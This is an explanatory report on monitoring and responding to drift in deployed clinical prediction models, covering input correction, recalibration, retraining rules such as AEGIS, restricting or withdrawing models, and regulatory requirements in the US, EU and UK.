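| Performance and reliance both steady | Carry on | Hospital |
| One input measured or coded differently | Correct the input | Hospital or its laboratory |
| Patients still ranked well, but risks too high or too low | Recalibrate | Manufacturer, or the hospital for its own model |
| Patients ranked worse | Retrain | Manufacturer, or the hospital for its own model |
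| Performance worse in one group or on one scanner | Restrict use | Hospital |
| Results worse than care without the model | Withdraw | Hospital or manufacturer |

No action in the table clearly suits a model that performs as well as before but for different reasons. In the later period of the moving-mean example, leaving the model alone risks a sharp drop in AUROC if the scanner mark stops correlating with disease, but erasing the mark from the embeddings would lower the AUROC immediately.

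The hospital can keep using such a model if it records which change would make the model unreliable. Here that is a change in which patients get portable X-rays, so the radiology department should warn the monitoring team before changing that policy. The hospital can also ask the manufacturer for a version trained without the shortcut.

### Correcting an input: the new test kit at Clalit

Clalit used a model to predict which chronically ill patients would need hospital care within a year, and nurses followed up patients according to their predicted risk. The model consisted of decision trees with 48 inputs, so it had no embeddings, and Clalit monitored the inputs directly. Noori and colleagues report that in mid-2023 the monitor detected a shift in lactate dehydrogenase (LDH), an enzyme that damaged tissue releases into the blood. Staff traced the shift to a new LDH testing kit that Clalit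 had introduced in March.

The switch was centralised, yet the shift kept growing for 18 months. The model uses each patient's most recent result, so a patient's input changed only at the next blood test. A monitor that compared each month with the month before could easily have missed such a gradual shift.

A laboratory can find the correction for such an input by running both kits on the same blood samples. If the new kit reads 10% higher, for example, dividing its results by 1.1 puts them back on the old scale. Software must apply the correction only to results from the new kit, so each record needs the date of the test or the name of the kit.

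Noori and colleagues simulated the model's predictions with and without a correction, but don't report whether Clalit applied one. After 18 months, the uncorrected values would have changed the predicted risk by more than 0.1 percentage points for nearly 10% of patients, and by more than one percentage point for about 1%. Using the model without a correction would have done little harm in this case, but a similar change in a blood test with more influence on the predictions could have altered which patients the nurses called.

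Correcting the input leaves the model unchanged, so evidence from its earlier tests still applies if the correction is right. The intensive-care unit in Bern had to check such a correction on a larger scale when the hospital replaced its data system in 2024. The developers wrote new software to translate the records, tested the warning model on past patients from the new system, and then ran it silently for a short time before doctors received any alerts.

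### Recalibrating for the wrong kind of shift

Recalibration changes the predicted risks but keeps patients in the same order. If only the prevalence has changed, from π to π′, the correction is

new odds = old odds × [π′/(1 − π′)] / [π/(1 − π)]

where the odds are the risk divided by 1 minus the risk. If prevalence rises from 10% to 20%, the odds increase by a factor of 2.25, and a predicted risk of 20% becomes 36%.

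The same formula does harm if the real cause is a new scanner. In the earlier example, a scanner that doubled the false-positive rate made the prevalence appear to be 23% when it was still 10%. The formula would then raise a predicted risk of 20% to 40%, adding to the excess alerts the scanner had already caused.

Prediction alignment assumes the opposite, that the mix of sick and well patients has stayed the same. It gives each new patient the score of the equally ranked patient in the reference window, so a patient at the 90th percentile of the new scores receives the 90th percentile score from the old ones. This needs no outcome data and can correct for a scanner that raises or stretches all scores.

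But if the prevalence has really risen, alignment hides the increase. The earlier model has a sensitivity of 80%, and its alert rate correctly rises from 17% to 24% when prevalence doubles from 10% to 20%. If its scores follow a bell curve with the same spread among sick and well patients, alignment returns the alert rate to 17% and lowers sensitivity to 67%. Among 1,000 patients, 200 of them sick, the model then misses 66 sick patients instead of 40. The average predicted risk also returns to its old value of 10%, half the true rate.

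The procedure by Roschewitz and colleagues for separating prevalence shift from covariate shift can suggest which correction to use, but staff should confirm the choice on labelled cases. With enough outcomes they can avoid both assumptions and fit the correction directly:

log(new odds) = a + b × log(old odds)

Changing a raises or lowers every predicted risk, and changing b makes the risks more or less extreme. Neither change affects the AUROC as long as b is positive. If one scanner caused the problem, staff should fit a and b only to patients scanned on it, because a correction fitted to everyone would make the predicted risks less accurate for patients scanned on the other machines.

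### Retraining after a shift

Retraining can help a model that now ranks patients badly, but it can also make the model rely more on a shortcut, as refitting the head did in the two-feature example. Before release, staff should repeat the reliance tests on the retrained model and compare it with the old one on the same cases.

Subasri and colleagues tested whether an alarm is a good trigger for retraining. They simulated the use of their Toronto mortality model from March 2019 to August 2020. Each day they tested for a shift by applying MMD to the model's outputs for patients from the previous 14 days. They compared a locked model with versions retrained either at fixed intervals or after the test detected a shift.

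Updating the network when a shift was detected worked better than updating it at fixed intervals. The best settings used 1,000 hospital stays per test, a p-value threshold of 0.01, and the previous 60 days of data for each update, which allowed for delays in recording outcomes. Training for longer made the network overfit and forget earlier patterns. The researchers seem to have chosen these settings on the same period they used for the comparison, which would overstate the benefit to expect in new data.

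The paper reports a gain over the locked model during the pandemic of 0.44 in AUROC (standard deviation 0.02), which is hard to believe. The locked model's AUROC would have to be 0.56 or less, little better than guessing, but the original model scored between 0.75 and 0.87 in the five diagnostic groups whose results are given in the paper's text. A misplaced decimal point would explain the figure. The study therefore supports the direction of the effect (p = 0.007) but not its size. The p-value may also be too small, because consecutive 14-day windows share 13 days of patients.

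Because the trigger depends on the outputs, it would not respond to the change in the two-feature example.

Retraining a model for one hospital can harm its performance at another. When Subasri and colleagues fine-tuned a model on growing amounts of data from community hospitals, it became steadily worse for academic hospitals. In some of their transfer experiments they retrained only the last layer, which helps monitoring because the encoder stays fixed, so the stored reference embeddings remain valid.

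### A retraining rule that uses embeddings

Daouk, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Robust by Design*, use embeddings to decide which new images a kidney pathology model may learn from. The model examines glomeruli, the kidney's small filters, for signs of active inflammation in patients with lupus. The researchers trained five copies on images from three hospitals. A new image has to pass two checks:

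- **Familiar features.** Its embedding from the layer before the output must be close to the average training embedding. The limits for Euclidean and Mahalanobis distance exclude the most distant 20% of training images, and a similar limit applies to cosine similarity.
- **Low uncertainty.** The five copies each make 50 predictions with some of their units switched off at random. The entropy of the average prediction must be below about 0.247, the value that best separated right from wrong predictions on test images.

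The system then adds the image to the training data, with the model's own prediction as its label, and retrains the model. It accepts the new version only if AUROC, accuracy, sensitivity and specificity each fall by no more than 5% of their previous value and the entropy threshold rises by no more than 5%.

These rules make the system poorly suited to correcting a shift. Images from a new scanner are likely to fail the first check, so the model learns only from images like those it was already trained on. If it makes a wrong prediction with high confidence, it trains on that mistake. Daouk and colleagues acknowledge that the limits may exclude unusual cases, which they suggest people could review.

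The experiment doesn't show that the system prevents a loss of performance, because the new images were a random part of the original collection and so introduced no shift. The researchers retrained the model with five of these images, one at a time, in training sets of about 6,600 images. The AUROC hardly changed, but sensitivity fell each time, from 62.6% to between 59.9% and 61.1%. The model missed four to seven more of the roughly 257 inflamed glomeruli in the test set, probably because of randomness in training rather than the added image. Retraining also moved the entropy threshold from 0.247 to as low as 0.024, so a rule that depends on it would admit very different images after each update.

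A 5% tolerance is also risky if each version becomes the standard for the next. Ten updates that each lost 4% of the previous version's sensitivity would all pass, but together they would reduce sensitivity from 62.6% to about 42%.

### AEGIS: separate decisions on the old and new versions

Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, published a more complete set of rules on 13 October 2026. The researchers, most of them at the Karolinska Institutet in Sweden, treat the release of a retrained version and the safety of the version already in use as separate questions. AEGIS tests each new version on a fixed set of cases that never enters training, and checks these conditions in order (the thresholds are from a sepsis test and are only illustrative):

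| Decision on the new version | Condition in the sepsis test |
|---|---|
| Reject | Sensitivity below 0.65 |
| Clinical review | Sensitivity below 0.66, specificity below 0.60, or sensitivity more than 0.015 below the first version's 0.723 |
| Conditional approval, with closer monitoring | Drift score between 0.30 and 0.70 |
| Approve | None of the above |

To calculate the drift score, AEGIS compares each of 34 inputs with its reference distribution using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The score seems to be the share of inputs that have shifted. AEGIS raises a separate alarm about the version in use if that version performs too poorly on new cases or if the drift score exceeds 0.90. It can therefore approve a new version and raise an alarm about the old one at the same time, which makes the replacement more urgent.

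In the sepsis test, AEGIS assessed a model made of decision trees over 11 rounds. It approved the first six versions, which used data from one hospital. The researchers designed most of the later rounds to trigger particular decisions. Data from a second hospital led to conditional approval, and 25,000 corrupted records led to a rejection and an alarm. In the rejected version, sensitivity dropped to 0.428 while the AUROC was still 0.912, so a rule based only on the AUROC would have missed the failure.

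The rules appear to need more work, because AEGIS sent a version with a sensitivity of 0.702 to clinical review but approved one with 0.697 in the next round. In Afdideh and colleagues' comparison, simpler rules without the separate alarm would have sent both versions to review. The drift bands also leave a gap, because a score of 0.80 is too high for conditional approval and too low for an alarm.

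The researchers also tested the drift score on unaltered data from the two hospitals. With batches of 100 patients, every batch from the second hospital scored higher than every batch from the first, but none reached the threshold of 0.30. With batches of 200 patients, 11% of the second hospital's batches reached the threshold, and with batches of 500, all of them did. There were no false alarms in 100 batches from the first hospital, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%.

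In a second test, on a network that outlined brain tumours on MRI scans, AEGIS required each version to do at least as well as the last one released. It rejected the last five versions, which scored 0.698 to 0.723 for overlap with the correct outline, compared with 0.742 for the released version. A rule that allowed a drop of slightly more than 0.019 would have approved all five, because each approved version would have lowered the standard for the next, a gradual decline that a fixed standard prevents.

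AEGIS tracked SHAP values but doesn't compare embeddings, and its drift score can't detect concept drift or a change in how inputs occur together. The SHAP feature rankings of the approved versions of the sepsis model had a correlation of about 0.90 or more with the first version's ranking, compared with 0.59 for the rejected version. Afdideh and colleagues suggest that a manufacturer could make approval conditional when such a measure changes. Their tests used only past data, so they show how the rules behave but not whether the rules would protect patients.

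### Restricting use or withdrawing the model

A hospital can often restrict a model without changing it. Vara, a Berlin company, announced in September 2026 that it had European certification for a system that reports clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist. Its monitor tracks changes in hardware and daily performance signals at each screening site. If these go outside set limits, radiologists at that site go back to reading every mammogram. The announcement doesn't give the limits or the number of sites that have had to do this.

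The hospital in Bern stopped sending doctors alerts from the first hour after admission. Doctors had complained of frequent alarms just after admission, and 16.5% of all logged alarms came in that first hour. The alarm rate in that hour was about the same for patients who later developed organ failure as for those who remained stable, and doctors were already watching new arrivals closely. The model kept running, so staff can still examine the withheld alerts.

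Withdrawing a model is right if patients would do better without it, and Michigan's committee withdrew the sepsis alert. But a model that has lost some sensitivity may still find patients whom staff would miss, so hospitals should compare care with the model to care without it, rather than compare the model to its former performance.

*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends that hospitals keep the ability to suspend a system or return to an earlier version. Reverting helps if the problem began with an update. If the patients or the scanner changed, the earlier version will receive the same changed data and may do no better.

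### Who decides and what to record

One named person should receive the alarms and have the authority to pause the model at any hour. A committee that includes doctors who use the model and someone who understands how it works can then choose the long-term response. Letting only the committee restart a paused model is safer, because the person on duty may be under pressure to restart it. The hospital should also tell the manufacturer, which may know of the same fault elsewhere.

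For each alarm, the hospital should record:

- the windows, encoder, layer and measure, with the distance and the threshold
- the versions of the model and of the software before it
- the result of each check, including the number of labelled cases
- the decision, the reasons for it and who made it
- the date of the next review and the result that would reverse the decision

The reason for retraining also matters for regulation. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) points out that retraining to repair drift has a different balance of benefit and risk from retraining for a new task, even if the technical steps are identical.

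If the checks uncover a fault, staff have to find the patients it affected. A log with one record per prediction, such as MedLog, makes this possible. The search should cover all predictions made since the fault began, not just those made since the alarm went off. At Clalit, the fault began several months before the alarm.

### What regulators require at the end of 2026

**United States.** The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan with a device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will test them and their possible effects. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make changes within its limits without a new submission. The agency's August 2025 guidance on these plans is final but not legally binding, according to Afdideh and colleagues. Carvalho (2025) counts only 15 devices with such a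 plan among the 1,016 AI devices approved by the end of 2024.

The rules are weaker on performance after deployment. *Beyond P-Values* (2026) notes that FDA guidance doesn't specify how to measure safety and effectiveness over time. The agency's adverse event database doesn't fill this gap, because a gradual loss of accuracy isn't a reportable event. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI embarks on post-deployment monitoring for AI as FDA oversight lags* reported in 2025 that the FDA was unable to assess how authorised models perform in practice.

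**European Union.** The Medical Devices Regulation is binding law and requires manufacturers to collect and evaluate data on their devices after sale, under a written surveillance plan included in the technical documentation. Article 72 of the EU's AI Act adds monitoring duties for high-risk AI systems, although, as Newsbeast notes, transitional deadlines apply. The Act exempts some changes from a new assessment if the manufacturer has documented them in advance. But according to Afdideh and colleagues, no EU law yet offers a full equivalent of the FDA's change control plans, and it is still unclear which modifications are substantial enough to need a new assessment.

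The UK government said in October 2026 that it would accept all 44 recommendations of a report on AI medical devices. According to Agência Brasil's *Reino Unido vai monitorar dispositivos médicos baseados em IA* (2026), devices will need continuous monitoring after approval. The government has promised a full implementation plan by spring 2027.

None of these accounts of the rules mentions a duty to compare embeddings or to test whether a model still relies on the same features. Afdideh and colleagues find that both the US and EU rules leave open which measures should trigger an update and what thresholds to use, so a manufacturer can include such checks in its own plan. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025) gives a simulated example for England's health service, in which the surveillance plan for a sepsis model includes regular audits for changes in feature importance.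 These audits use attributions rather than embeddings.
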